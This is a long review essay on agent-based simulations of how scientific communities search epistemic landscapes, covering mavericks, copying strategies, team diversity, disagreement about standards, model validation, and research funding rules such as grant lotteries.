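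The source of the ideas mattered more as problems grew. Firms that checked parts of other individual firms' set-ups did best in 31% of the landscapes with the fewest decisions, but in only 6–8% of the larger ones. In the rest, the catalogue was usually the better source because it combined the experience of many firms.

Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, followed 100 firms with 48 decisions each and measured how fast copying reduced the variety among them. Over 200 rounds, copying the best neighbour cut the share of distinct set-ups by 14 percentage points (from 98% to 84%), while checking whether practices from a catalogue fit cut it by only 6 points. The two methods had produced about equally good solutions by round 200, but the firms that checked were ahead by round 400. The catalogue firms both used a different source and checked the fit, so the comparison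 can't show which difference preserved the variety.

Comparing practices also helped more when firms were more varied. Being able to compare ten practices instead of one raised the score of the best solution found by 0.0091 in the most diverse population, but by only 0.0004 in the most uniform one, where the practices were much alike. Starting with nearly identical firms lowered the best score by 0.027, more than losing the ability to compare practices did, on a scale where good solutions scored about 0.74.

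But variety alone did not guarantee good results. When Almirall and Tucci forced every firm that borrowed to adopt the most popular practice, the firms became more different from one another, yet the best solution was worse. The imposed practice fitted each firm badly in a different way, and each firm made different changes to repair the damage. Variety that comes from such repairs does not show that a community is exploring well.

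These models probably make checking too easy. A firm can calculate how a practice would perform before committing to it, whereas a scientist often has to run the study to find out. Almirall and Tucci report that checking still helps when the estimates are quite noisy, but not when they are unrelated to the actual fit.

### Choosing a team of searchers

The shape of the landscape also affects who should be on a team. In a well-known simulation, Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) found that a random group of problem solvers usually beats a group of the best individual performers. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, showed that this result depends on the landscape being extremely rugged.

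The landscape is a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 1 and 100. A problem solver has three fixed jump lengths between 1 and 12 and moves whenever a jump leads to a higher point. In a team of nine, each member continues from the highest point that the previous one reached. Teams of randomly chosen problem solvers reached 94.8 on average, while teams of the nine best individuals reached 92.5. The best individuals tended to have nearly the same jump lengths, so they got stuck at the same points.

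On a random landscape, however, being the best is mostly luck. A problem solver's scores on two such loops are only weakly correlated (0.16). Grim and colleagues made the loop smoother by placing random values further apart and connecting them with slopes. When the values were four points apart on average, the correlation rose to 0.98, so good performers had a skill that carried over to other loops. From about this distance on, the teams of best individuals won, but only narrowly. At an average distance of six points, they scored 0.760 of the maximum, compared with 0.756 for the other teams.

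A wider range of possible jumps favoured random teams again. With values eight points apart, they won once jumps could be up to 24 points long. How the team members worked together also mattered. When all members searched at the same time and then continued from the best point any of them had found, teams that combined top performers with random members beat teams made up entirely of either, at every level of smoothness tested. This directly supports mixing strategies and, unlike Pöyhönen's result, does not require a rugged landscape.

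### Results by type of landscape

| Landscape | What helps | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Two smooth hills that wear out with use | Almost any way of learning works; herding costs a little time | Pöyhönen |
| Two hills among many dead ends, slow to wear out | Social learners with 10–20% individual learners | Pöyhönen |
| NK landscape with random values | Copying single changes unchecked barely affects the final score | Alexander and colleagues |
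| NK landscape with correlated values | Copying single changes saves much time | Alexander and colleagues |
| NK landscape, copying whole solutions | Copying any better neighbour, with independent work in between | Wu |
| NK landscape, copying parts of solutions | Checking the fit, especially when decisions are highly interdependent and firms are diverse | Almirall and Tucci |
| Loop with random values | Random teams instead of the best individuals | Grim and colleagues |
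| Smoother loop | The best individuals if the range of jumps is small, random teams if it is large; mixed teams if all search at once | Grim and colleagues |

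## When scientists misjudge or disagree about significance

In nearly all the simulations described so far, a single visit reveals exactly how significant an approach is, and everyone agrees on its significance. Real researchers sometimes give up a good approach because the first attempt went badly. They can also disagree about whether the same results matter. Dropping either assumption changes which kinds of dissent help a community.

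### When a visit gives the wrong answer

Mavericks avoid squares that others have visited, which saves effort as long as the others reported correctly. Alexander and colleagues suggest adding a chance that agents misperceive the significance of their approach and publish the mistake. If such mistakes happened often enough, mavericks could do badly, because they might avoid a misreported peak for a very long time.

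Alexander and colleagues did not simulate scientists misjudging significance, and the harm would probably depend on the landscape. On the smooth hills of the 2009 model, one misreported square would matter little, since the squares around it are almost as high. On a rugged landscape, a peak may have no good neighbours, so one bad report could cause others to miss it. Lone searchers would be less vulnerable because they ignore others' marks and may cross the same square again. Coverage would not reflect the problem, since a square counts as visited even if the visitor failed to recognise its worth.

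An invented example shows how much repeat visits can help. Suppose that each visit to a good approach has a 0.3 probability of missing its value. A community that visits once loses the approach 30% of the time. If three people visit independently, the probability that all of them miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

This doesn't mean that researchers should usually go back. Suppose that an approach had a probability p of being good before anyone tried it, and that poor approaches never look good. After one disappointing visit, the probability that it is good is

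0.3p ÷ (0.3p + 1 − p).

If p was 10% before the failure, it is now about 3%, so an untried approach with a 10% chance is the better bet and the maverick is right to move on. If p was 50%, it is still 23%, and going back is better. With these numbers, returning to an abandoned approach beats trying a new one only if p was originally more than about 27%. The best candidates for a second look are therefore approaches that people had good reason to believe in before the failure.

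The example also assumes that everyone knows how many visits there have been. Every visit on a landscape leaves a record, but real scientists often leave failures unpublished, so an approach that looks untried may have failed several times already. McElreath and Smaldino (2015) point out in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* that nobody can weigh a first finding or a replication without knowing how many studies went unpublished.

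### When the errors are correlated

Three visits reduce the risk to 2.7% only if the visitors' errors are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the field lacks an instrument the approach needs and every visit fails, and that otherwise each visitor has a separate 12.5% chance of missing the value. A single visit still fails 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but all three visits fail about 20% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125<sup>3</sup>). Even a hundred visits would not bring the risk below 20%. To reduce it further, someone has to return with a different instrument, or at least without the assumption that misled the others.

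*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) found that agreement between repeated studies can mislead in a similar way. Its simulated scientists try to identify which of 14 statistical models generated the data. At each step, a randomly chosen scientist proposes a model and compares it with the current consensus on fresh data, and the winner becomes the consensus. *Theory testers* propose models close to the consensus, and *boundary testers* only add interactions between variables to it. *Mavericks* pick any of the 14 at random. Unlike Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks, they ignore earlier work instead of avoiding it, so they can propose a model that has already lost.

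The table shows how much of the time the consensus was the true model. The Akaike and Schwarz criteria are common rules for choosing between models, and both penalise complexity.

| Community | Akaike criterion | Schwarz criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 99% theory testers | 47% | 67% |
| 99% mavericks | 41% | 72% |
| 99% boundary testers | 25% | 48% |
| Equal mix | 36% | 62% |

In a second set of simulations, Devezer and colleagues added *replicators*, who repeat the previous comparison with new data. In communities dominated by boundary testers, the replications almost always confirmed the original result, yet these communities took a long time to find the true model and spent little time on it. They often compared two wrong models, one of which fitted the data much better, so repeating the comparison with new data selected the same wrong model again.

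Devezer and colleagues conclude that a diverse community does well across several goals at once. But the equal mix ranks third of four in time spent at the truth under both criteria. Diversity here mainly protects a community that doesn't know which strategy is bad from relying too heavily on it. The mavericks' success may not carry over to larger problems, since someone who picks at random from 14 models will soon find the right one.

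In *Landscapes and Bandits*, Huang (2023) built a model with noisy signals and found that noise often improved a group's search by making its members explore more. A community that suffers from herding may therefore benefit from its members' mistakes, even though each mistake can also lead them to miss a good approach.

### Tolerance for failure

Pöyhönen's results for mixed communities did not show whether a community of moderates would do as well as a mixture of social and individual learners. Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, in *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, tested this with a modified version of the broadcasting model. They put 40 agents on a 40-by-40 grid with two equally high hills and added bumps of three sizes. In uniform groups, all agents had the same threshold for learning from others. In mixed groups, the thresholds varied around the same average,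 which ranged from 0.1 (very conformist) to 0.9 (fairly independent). They measured success as the share of all significance a group extracted in 400 steps.

Across 3,000 runs, mixed groups did no better than uniform groups with the same average threshold. On bumpier landscapes, a higher average helped, but the extra benefit was small beyond about 0.5. Sulik and colleagues infer that earlier models may have shown the value of moderate non-conformity rather than diversity. This seriously challenges the case for mixing strategies but doesn't settle it, because even their most independent agents learn from a colleague who offers one unit of height per step, and are less extreme than the individual learners in previous models.

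Sulik and colleagues then changed how agents respond to setbacks. Normally an agent reconsiders its direction as soon as it loses any height. A tolerant agent keeps going if it loses no more than a set amount in one step. Another 9,000 runs compared tolerances of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, with these effects:

| Landscape and average threshold | More tolerance in uniform groups | More tolerance in mixed groups |
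|---|---|---|
| Small bumps, any average | Little change | Worse |
| Larger bumps, conformist average | Little change | Much better |
| Larger bumps, independent average | Little change | Slightly worse |

Diversity helped only when agents tolerated some failure, and only in fairly conformist groups on bumpy landscapes. Sulik and colleagues argue that tolerance is not just a form of independence, because uniform groups would then have benefited from it too. But they compared groups with the same average threshold. Making everyone less conformist also improved results on bumpy landscapes, so a conformist community might gain as much from becoming less conformist as from becoming diverse and tolerant.

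Tolerance in this model means continuing with an approach through a stretch of poor results, not returning to it after giving it up. The agents always see true heights, so the bumps are real features of the landscape, not errors of observation. The study gives funders some support for letting a project continue after a disappointing year, but none for reopening one that ended long ago.

### When scientists value results differently

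Two scientists can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about which approach is best, because they have different aims. Climate modellers who want to predict global averages will judge a model differently from those who study one region. In photosynthesis research, Justus von Liebig wanted to improve crop production, while Adolf von Baeyer wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later researchers with other aims adapted parts of earlier models.

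Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, add disagreement about significance, which they call **evaluative diversity**, to an NK landscape. In the main version, 30 scientists choose approaches with ten components, and the value of each component depends on five others. Each component's value in each possible context has a probability d of being controversial. All scientists give the same score to a value that is not controversial. For a controversial value, the program draws between two and five different scores and assigns one of them to each scientist at random.

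Scientists disagree less than d suggests, because they often share a view even on controversial points. With d = 0.3, two scientists disagree about a given component about 20% of the time, or on two of the ten components in an average approach.

The scientists change one component at a time and copy the best approach on offer, much as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but each judges by their own standards. Michelini and Osorio varied two features of communication:

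- **What scientists share.** They share either only the approach they currently use, or also the one they tried most recently, even if they rejected it.
- **Whom they share it with.** They are connected either to everybody or only to their neighbours in a ring.

Michelini and Osorio ran each combination 500 times for 150 steps. They measured success as the average rating that scientists gave their own current approaches.

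When everyone had the same standards, sharing rejected approaches made almost no difference, because what one scientist rejected was no use to the others. Communities connected in a ring ended up with better approaches than fully connected ones, as Lazer and Friedman would have predicted. When standards varied, communities did best if everyone was connected and shared rejected approaches too.

Suppose a psychologist who wants to see natural behaviour tries filming pretend play in a laboratory, dislikes the result and goes back to watching children at home. A colleague who wants precise measurements might find the laboratory method ideal, but will never hear of it if the psychologist publishes only the home study. Michelini and Osorio call such second-hand discoveries "proxy serendipity". They explain that a ring is worse for this kind of community because the only person between the two may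 have no use for the laboratory method either, and so won't adopt it and pass it on.

### When diverse standards help

With full communication, diverse communities overtook the best communities with shared standards once d reached about 0.3. The advantage depended on several conditions:

- **Number of views.** At d = 0.3, the diverse community won if there were up to ten different scores for each controversial component, but lost if there were only two.
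- **Time.** Communities with shared standards were well ahead for roughly the first 30 to 40 steps.
- **Difficulty.** Greater interdependence between components hurt communities with shared standards more than diverse, well-connected ones.

Diverse communities also had more consistent results, because they depended less on where their members happened to start.

The program draws everyone's scores from the same range, so each scientist's personal landscape is as hard to search as a shared one. The gain from different standards must therefore come from the search itself, rather than from scientists being easier to satisfy. A scientist hears about approaches that colleagues found by climbing towards other peaks, and some of these lie above the local peak where the scientist would otherwise have stopped.

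The comparison may still overstate the benefit of diversity, because all the scientists copy the best approach available. Communities with shared standards might catch up with diverse ones under Wu's rule of copying any better approach, which Michelini and Osorio did not test.

A more important limit is how success is measured. Michelini and Osorio repeated the analysis assuming that one randomly chosen scientist had the correct standards and everyone else was mistaken. Diverse communities then never outperformed communities with shared standards, and did worse as diversity increased. So the main result applies to fields with several legitimate goals. If a field has one goal, such as a vaccine that works, disagreement about what counts as progress is partly error, and scientists with the wrong standards will settle on the wrong approaches.

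Even then, averaging over all members may undervalue diverse communities. When a field needs only one working vaccine, the best approach anyone finds matters more than the average, and diverse communities explored more approaches in total.

The model also assumes that communication takes no effort and always succeeds, although people with different standards often struggle to understand each other. Scientists have little reason to write up approaches they rejected, since they get almost no credit for it. Michelini and Osorio therefore recommend funding research with diverse goals only if it comes with incentives to share everything.

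The advice to share openly may be wrong for disagreements about what the evidence shows. In *Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence*, Michelini, Osorio and Houkes simulated scientists who share all their data but differ on how strongly it supports a hypothesis. The more data they shared, the more likely the community was to polarise. Open sharing helps people with different goals find useful approaches, but it won't necessarily lead them to agree on a disputed fact.

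### Three kinds of dissenter

People use "contrarian" for researchers who would behave very differently from one another on a landscape. The table separates three types, though one person can fit more than one.

| Dissenter | What they do | When this helps | Closest simulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | Goes where nobody has been | Good approaches remain untried | Weisberg and Muldoon's maverick, Thoma's explorer |
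| Dissenter on values | Judges the same results by other standards | Several goals are legitimate and people share what they reject | Michelini and Osorio's scientists |
| Reviver | Returns to an approach that others gave up | The earlier failure was a mistake, and the reviver is unlikely to repeat it | Devezer and colleagues' maverick, but only by chance |

Suppose a good approach failed once because of a faulty instrument. A pioneer will avoid it because somebody has already tried it. A dissenter on values may take it up if the published results suit their goals, but has no particular reason to doubt the report. Only a reviver sets out to check whether the failure was genuine.

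The evidence for these types is very uneven. Modellers have studied pioneers in detail, and Michelini and Osorio provide a first test of dissent about values. None of these simulations includes a reviver, someone who picks out abandoned approaches that once looked promising and tries them under different conditions. Devezer and colleagues' mavericks return to rejected models only at random, and their replicators repeat only the most recent comparison. Results that favour pioneers are therefore not evidence for funding revivers, including those who take up an abandoned alignment agenda, because the maverick rule would steer researchers away from that work.

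## What idealised simulations can show, and checks against real searchers

Each simulation's result depends on its assumptions, so a funder needs to know which of them hold in a real field. Philosophers of science disagree about how much the models can help with that, partly because they disagree about what such models are for.

### Is it enough to show that something is possible?

Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, sorts the explanations that a simulation can offer by how much we know about the conditions behind them:

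- A **how-actually explanation** says that one thing happened because of another, under conditions that we know held in the case at hand.
- A **causal how-possibly explanation** says that a cause could have this effect under conditions we can specify, whether or not they hold in a particular field.
- An **epistemically opaque how-possibly explanation** says that the cause could have this effect under some conditions, but we may not know which ones.

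Šešelja argues that highly idealised models typically give only opaque explanations when they first appear, and that later work can make them less opaque. Thoma's model is partly opaque because it specifies the range at which a mix starts to help, but nobody can yet say which real fields meet that condition.

Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, argue that showing something is merely possible has very little value. They borrow a caricature from the economist Paul Pfleiderer, a model of drinking that excludes liver disease, job loss and other "distortions" and concludes that people should drink all day. The reasoning is valid, but we learn nothing about alcohol from it because the model leaves out everything that makes heavy drinking a bad idea. A landscape on which visits require no resources and always succeed might have the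 same defect, if limited resources and the risk of failure are the main reasons why real scientists stay close to their colleagues.

Šešelja cites Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), who argue that a model built to show that something can happen need not be validated against data. Arguments for its plausibility and simplified historical cases can support it instead.

Both sides have a point, because whether an idealised simulation is enough evidence depends on the claim. The corrected lone searchers are a counterexample to the claim that researchers *must* keep track of one another to spread out, and one counterexample is enough to refute it, however artificial. A recommendation to fund more mavericks is a prediction about what would happen in a particular field if funding shifted to them, and showing that an outcome is possible can't support that prediction.

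### Models as tools for argument

Aydinonat and colleagues think critics are wrong to judge a single model by how similar it is to the world. They treat a model as one premise in a larger argument, and they distinguish three layers. The philosophical argument makes a claim about science, such as that diversity helps. The conceptual model gives the terms of that claim definite meanings, so that "diversity" becomes a mix of three search rules. The computer program then works out the consequences.

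An argument from a simulation can fail because the program does not match the conceptual model, or because the conceptual model does not match real research. The follower's coding error was a failure of the first kind. The program calculates coverage correctly, but coverage is a doubtful measure of a research community's success, and checking the code would never reveal that problem.

Aydinonat and colleagues also recommend judging a family of models together. The 2009 model looks poor by itself, but the attempts to repair it showed that the benefit of a strategy mix depends on how far scientists can move, how rugged the landscape is and how many resources exploring takes. No single model established all of that. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't support the original conclusion.

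In *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, Pesonen (2024) argues that models can be useful without being accurate. People who work with a simulation gradually form a mental picture of it, and can then predict roughly what a change would do without running the program. They also gain a vocabulary to discuss processes too complicated to follow in their heads. Simple models do this best because their main idea is easy to grasp and pass on. Pesonen thinks this helps explain why so much of the field builds on a few templates.

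The distinction between a spread of effort and a strategy mix is a good example of what Pesonen has in mind. It came from debates about simulations, and it is useful to a funder even if all the numbers in those simulations are wrong.

But a memorable picture can also outlast the evidence for it. The maverick who leads stranded followers uphill is easy to imagine, and authors went on citing the 2009 conclusion long after others had reported the errors in print. Pesonen acknowledges a related danger, that theory and models may reinforce each other without being checked against data.

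The two camps differ less on policy than they seem to. Pesonen agrees that recommendations usually involve prediction and that nobody has calibrated or validated the current models for it. Michelini and Šešelja (2026), in *Epistemology of Agent-Based Modeling*, treat models as tools for argument but hold that exploration, explanation and prediction each require different standards. A funder can be relaxed about a simulation's realism when using it to think of questions, but not when using it to set a budget.

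### Three separate tests

Anyone who wants to rely on a simulation has three things to check, and a model can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

| Test | How to run it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code do what the text says? | Compare them line by line, or write a new program from the text | Whether the rules are sensible |
| Does the result survive other assumptions? | Vary the numbers, then replace the idealisations | Whether an assumption nobody varied is doing the work |
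| Does it match a real community? | Compare its mechanisms, inputs and outputs with data | Whether it would match a different community |

The 2009 model failed the first test, and its main claims have mostly failed the second. Weisberg and Muldoon did not attempt the third.

The second test has two parts. *Sensitivity analysis* changes the model's numbers, such as the size of the community, and *derivational robustness analysis* changes its idealisations, for example by letting approaches wear out with use. Šešelja warns that a result can hold under both and still depend on an assumption nobody thought to change. This worry applies to landscape models because in nearly all of them a visit reveals an approach's true value. Their agreement on a result therefore can't show that it would hold among scientists who make mistakes.

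For the third test, Šešelja distinguishes checks on a model's mechanisms, inputs and outputs. For a landscape model, one could check whether real scientists avoid topics that others have tried (a mechanism), how far they can see (an input), and whether the simulated careers look like real ones (an output).

### A worked example: stomach ulcers

A related family of models, in which scientists choose between two rival theories instead of moving around a map, best illustrates the tests. The history of peptic ulcer research inspired Kevin Zollman's (2010) model. In the first half of the twentieth century, some researchers blamed bacteria for ulcers and others blamed stomach acid. A large study in the 1950s, which had a methodological error, reported that the human stomach contains no bacteria, and the field dropped the bacterial theory. About 30 years later Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, a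 real example of the reviver, discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, now known to be the main cause.

Zollman asked whether the mistaken result had spread too widely. In the simulation, each scientist runs 1,000 trials per round of the theory that currently looks better to them and shares the results with some or all of the others. The better theory succeeds in 50% of trials and the worse one in 49.9%, so in a single comparison of 1,000 trials each, the worse theory comes out ahead about 48% of the time. Communities arranged in a ring, where everyone heard from two neighbours, settled on the better theory more often than communities where everyone heard from everyone. In the fully connected groups, misleading early results could persuade everyone at once that the worse theory was better.

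Šešelja reports that Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied the model's parameters and found that the ring does best only in a small part of the range, where the theories are nearly equal, the community is small and data are scarce.

Frey and Šešelja replaced the idealisations with a model in which the gap between the theories' success rates grows as research proceeds. This fits the history, since antibiotics now cure about 90% of ulcers and antacids less than 30%. They also modelled scientists who switch only after the rival theory has looked better for ten rounds, and scientists who treat theories as equally good unless the gap exceeds 0.1. When scientists behaved in either way, the ring was no longer faster at reaching agreement on the better theory, and was sometimes slower.

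They then adapted the model to the ulcer case, keeping only runs in which both theories had supporters at the start, as they did historically. They left out communities of scientists with the 0.1 margin because these never agreed on the wrong theory, whereas the real community did. In all the remaining scenarios, the ring agreed on the wrong theory for less time than the fully connected group did. Changing the network sometimes helped less than making scientists slower to switch theories.

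So a result that fails as a general rule may still hold in particular cases, and history can help identify them. But this is only modest support for Zollman's explanation. Frey and Šešelja used the historical outcome to select the scenarios, so that outcome can't also count as a successful prediction. The landscape model closest to this kind of work is Harnagel's funding model, which takes some of its settings from publication data.

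### People searching an artificial landscape

Another way to check a simulation is to replace the simulated agents with people. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) did this in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, with 256 online experiments. Groups of 16 people played a game, searching a hidden map for oil over 15 rounds. Each player could see where three others had drilled and how much they had found. The map had one main peak among many smaller bumps, so a player could easily settle for a mediocre spot. Mason and Watts varied who could see whom, so that news of a good find spread faster in some groups than in others.

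Groups that shared information did better on average than people searching independently, because good finds spread. Groups in which information spread quickly also did better than those in which it spread slowly, although Lazer and Friedman's simulation would have predicted the opposite on a map like this. Mason and Watts explain the difference by how people chose between copying and exploring, which depended on the network and on what they stood to gain.

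This fits Wu's result that fast communication does less harm when agents copy less readily. However, 15 rounds may be too few to show the advantage of slow communication, which tends to appear late in simulations.

The experimenters in a study like this made the map, so they know the value of every spot, including those where nobody drilled, and can say exactly what a group missed. This is a great advantage over studying real science. But the players are not doing research. They can try a new spot in seconds, moving doesn't make any of their training useless, and they get a correct score every time. A finding about how people copy in the game is therefore stronger evidence about human copying in general than about scientists with careers to protect.

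Researchers have also begun to run such experiments with AI agents, as in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026). AI agents make large groups cheap to study, but they are doubtful stand-ins for people. Agents built on the same language model may behave similarly, which would make a group less varied than its size suggests.

*The Diversity Gap*, a review article in psychology, reports that quantitative studies of cognitive diversity in groups sometimes find a benefit, often find none and sometimes find harm. It argues that the benefits are clearest in complex, creative work with many stages, mainly when people are posing problems and generating hypotheses. Landscape models represent this part of research badly because the programmer fixes the list of research questions before the run begins. Agents can move between those questions but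 cannot add new ones.

### Search patterns in publication records

Publication records show what scientists chose when their careers were at stake. Zhang and colleagues built their map of computer science from the titles and abstracts of about 4.4 million papers. One program turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers with similar content, and a second program reduced these lists to two dimensions. A scientist's career is a path on this map from paper to paper.

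The lengths of scientists' moves follow an exponential distribution, so only about 0.7% (e<sup>−5</sup>) would be more than five times the average length. Many foraging animals are thought to search differently, combining short moves with occasional very long ones. Scientists also keep returning to a home area. When Zhang and colleagues divided the map into a 20-by-20 grid, 24% of moves stayed in the same cell, compared with 18% when they shuffled the order of each scientist's papers. They estimate that a scientist's second most visited cell gets a little under half as many papers as the first. Five other datasets, from physics to social science, gave similar results.

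These findings support one assumption of the 2009 model, that scientists change their approach gradually. But they can't distinguish followers from mavericks, because the two types differ in the direction of their moves, not the length.

Zhang and colleagues also found that scientists who ranged widely had no lasting increase in output and had lower impact. But disruptive findings came more often from wide-ranging moves, up to a point beyond which moving further made little difference. This resembles Thoma's explorers, who find less themselves while helping others find more. The resemblance is only suggestive, since a newcomer to a subfield may get fewer citations simply for being unknown there.

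Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery*, came closer to estimating a search rule. They treated biomedical chemistry as a network in which each finding links two entities, such as a molecule and another molecule it affects. They used millions of papers and patents to infer which kinds of links scientists prefer to study. Scientists typically followed a conservative strategy, building up knowledge around molecules already known to be important, and they became more conservative over time. Simulations on part of the network suggested that this strategy works well in a young field but slows discovery in a mature one, where taking more risks and publishing failures would help.

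This is better evidence for bolder research than any landscape model provides, because both the network and the starting strategy come from real science. However, the network contains only links that somebody eventually published, so the simulations can estimate how much faster scientists might have made those discoveries, but not what they missed.

The same limitation is easier to see in Zhang and colleagues' map. Its dense regions are where many people have published, which may not be where the most important truths are. The map omits approaches that nobody tried and those whose results nobody published. The sample also includes only scientists with at least ten papers, so it leaves out anyone who took a long jump early on, found nothing and left the field.

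## Funding rules, lotteries and landscapes that change

A scientist may leave a field because they have run out of grants rather than ideas. In the models described so far, every agent can work on whatever it likes until the simulation ends. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* instead has a central funder decide which research goes ahead. All the researchers in the model search in the same simple way, so any difference in how widely they spread comes from the funding rule. The model can therefore show how funding rules affect the spread of effort, but it provides no evidence for or against a mix of search strategies.

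### How the funder chooses

Each run starts with a new map of randomly placed hills. In the main experiments there is one hill per 100 squares and one researcher per 200, so a map of 100 by 100 has 100 hills and 50 researchers. A step represents a year, a grant lasts between two and seven years, and a run covers 50 years. Every year goes as follows:

1. Researchers whose grants have ended report their results, which adds the significance of their square to the community's total.
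2. Each of them proposes to move to the highest square next to their own.
3. Newcomers propose projects on random squares. There are enough of them to bring the number of applicants up to the original number of researchers.
4. The funder awards as many grants as have just ended. With grants of about five years, one applicant in five succeeds.
5. Everyone who fails leaves the simulation.

The funder knows exactly how much a project is worth if it lies within two squares, in any direction, of a past or present project, and knows nothing about the worth of projects farther away. Avin took this range from an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in which reviewers gave the best scores to proposals where about half of the key terms were new to the literature. Scores dropped steeply once more than 70% were new. Avin interprets this to mean that a project three squares away from all earlier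 work would have almost no chance with reviewers.

Avin compared five rules, which have plainer names here:

| Rule | Who gets the grants |
|---|---|
| Perfect selection | The applicants on the highest squares, in sight or not |
| Visible merit | The highest applicants in sight; all others fail |
| Lottery | Applicants drawn at random |
| Incumbents only | Everyone who already has a grant, and no newcomers |
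| Triage | Half the grants go by visible merit, half by lottery among applicants out of sight |

Perfect selection is a benchmark that no real funder could achieve. Visible merit represents peer review, but it is more accurate than real peer review in one way, because real panels make mistakes even about familiar work.

### Discoveries that lower or raise significance

Pöyhönen's agents wore out their approaches gradually. In Avin's model, a finished project immediately reduces the significance of its square to zero, because several years of work should exhaust an approach. After a major discovery, which Avin defines as one worth at least about 70% of the highest point on the map, the surrounding squares lose some of their significance, since similar results would now be less surprising. A new hill also appears at a random place, representing a line of research the discovery opened up.

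Avin's *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015) illustrates the rise in significance with the history of DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery showed that purified DNA could pass a trait from one bacterium to another. Most biologists still expected genes to consist of proteins, because they believed DNA repeated its four components in a simple pattern. Erwin Chargaff then found that the proportions of these components differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published an experiment similar to Avery's, which helped turn genetics towards DNA.

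The example shows that one result can make another more valuable, but it doesn't fit the simulation exactly. Chargaff's finding raised the value of work on the same molecule, whereas the model's new hills appear anywhere. The location matters because a funder who sees only explored ground would easily notice a hill next to the discovery that created it.

### Results on more and less changeable maps

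Avin did not compare the rules on a map that never changes. If all researchers kept their grants on such a map, they would climb the nearest hill and then collect the same significance again with every grant, which Avin considers unrealistic. In the closest experiment, the only change to the map is that finished squares are exhausted. Perfect selection accumulated the most significance in that experiment, by a margin that varied with map size. In a test on a 150 by 150 map, visible merit also protected the funder from very poor individual projects better than the lottery did.

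When all three processes were running, the lottery and triage did about as well as perfect selection on large maps. Even a funder who knows every project's current worth can't tell what it will be worth when the grant ends. Selecting by visible merit also lost most of its advantage in avoiding poor projects.

The comparison between visible merit and the lottery depends on the size of the map and on how far the funder sees. These results all come from maps with the three processes running:

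| Map | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | Visible merit and triage beat the lottery | *Funding Science by Lottery* |
| 200 × 200 | The lottery and triage beat visible merit | *Funding Science by Lottery* |
| 150 × 150, funder sees 2–3 squares | The lottery beats visible merit | Avin |
| 150 × 150, funder sees 4–5 squares | Triage still beats visible merit | Avin |

Avin measures totals in arbitrary units and averages only five runs per rule, so the ranking of the rules is more meaningful than the size of the differences between them. Triage is the safest choice in these simulations because it does well on both small and large maps. Avin argues that the large maps are the realistic ones. For example, a funding panel on new cancer therapies could probably receive more than 10,000 distinct proposals.

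### Why the funder keeps paying for explored ground

Visible merit strongly favours people who already have grants, as a rough calculation from Avin's settings shows. Each project lets the funder see 21 squares, so the 50 initial projects reveal about 10% of a 100 by 100 map, allowing for some overlap.

In a typical early year, 10 grants end. The 10 researchers who held them apply again, and all are in sight because they propose to move only one square. The other 40 applicants are newcomers on random squares, so only about four of them are in sight. That leaves about 14 eligible applicants for 10 grants, so at least about six grants must be renewals. The number is probably higher, since returning researchers have picked the best square near them and newcomers have not. Under the lottery, only two of the 10 grants would be renewals on average.

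The choice then reinforces itself, because a grant near explored ground reveals a few more squares nearby and next year's eligible proposals come from the same area. Meanwhile, discoveries there reduce the area's significance. If one of them opens a new hill at a random place, there is a 90% chance at this stage that its top is out of sight, in which case the funder rejects any proposal to work there. Assessing proposals more carefully would not help, because the funder already judges correctly the ones it can judge.

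This also explains why a high renewal rate is a poor sign of quality in the model. Renewal rates were high under visible merit, which did badly over 50 years, and low under perfect selection, which did well. Some newcomers always start at higher points on the landscape than the incumbents occupy, and a funder who could see this would fund them.

An earlier version of the paper, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, attributes the lottery's large lead on a 500 by 500 map to new hills appearing out of sight. It also suggests that merit-based funding draws researchers to the same promising area, where one group's breakthrough makes the others' work less valuable. Perhaps for this reason, funding only incumbents did slightly better than funding by visible merit on the smallest map.

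The effect of map size is harder to explain in the later paper. In the earlier version, researchers were more thinly spread on larger maps, so the funder saw a smaller share of the map. The later experiments kept the density of researchers the same, so the funder starts with about 10% of any map in view. Visible merit must therefore do worse on large maps for some other reason, which Avin does not identify.

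### Where the newcomers come from

A lottery can fund work in neglected areas only if somebody applies to do it. In Avin's model this is never a problem, because newcomers propose projects evenly across the landscape, including in areas where nobody has ever worked. Most real newcomers, however, trained in an existing laboratory. In *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, Sakamoto (2023) made it possible to adjust how evenly newcomers' proposals are spread. He also added baseline funding as an alternative to the lottery, giving every scientist the same small amount of money.

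Sakamoto's model has 20 scientists on a 101-by-101 grid with four hills. They share 50 units of money per round, and one unit pays for one visit on average. A fixed share of the money goes to the five scientists who found the most significance in the previous round. The rest goes either to five lottery winners or to all 20 scientists equally. Any scientist who does no research for two rounds in a row drops out. With a set probability, the replacement comes from another discipline and starts on a random square. Otherwise, the replacement starts on the same square as an existing scientist.

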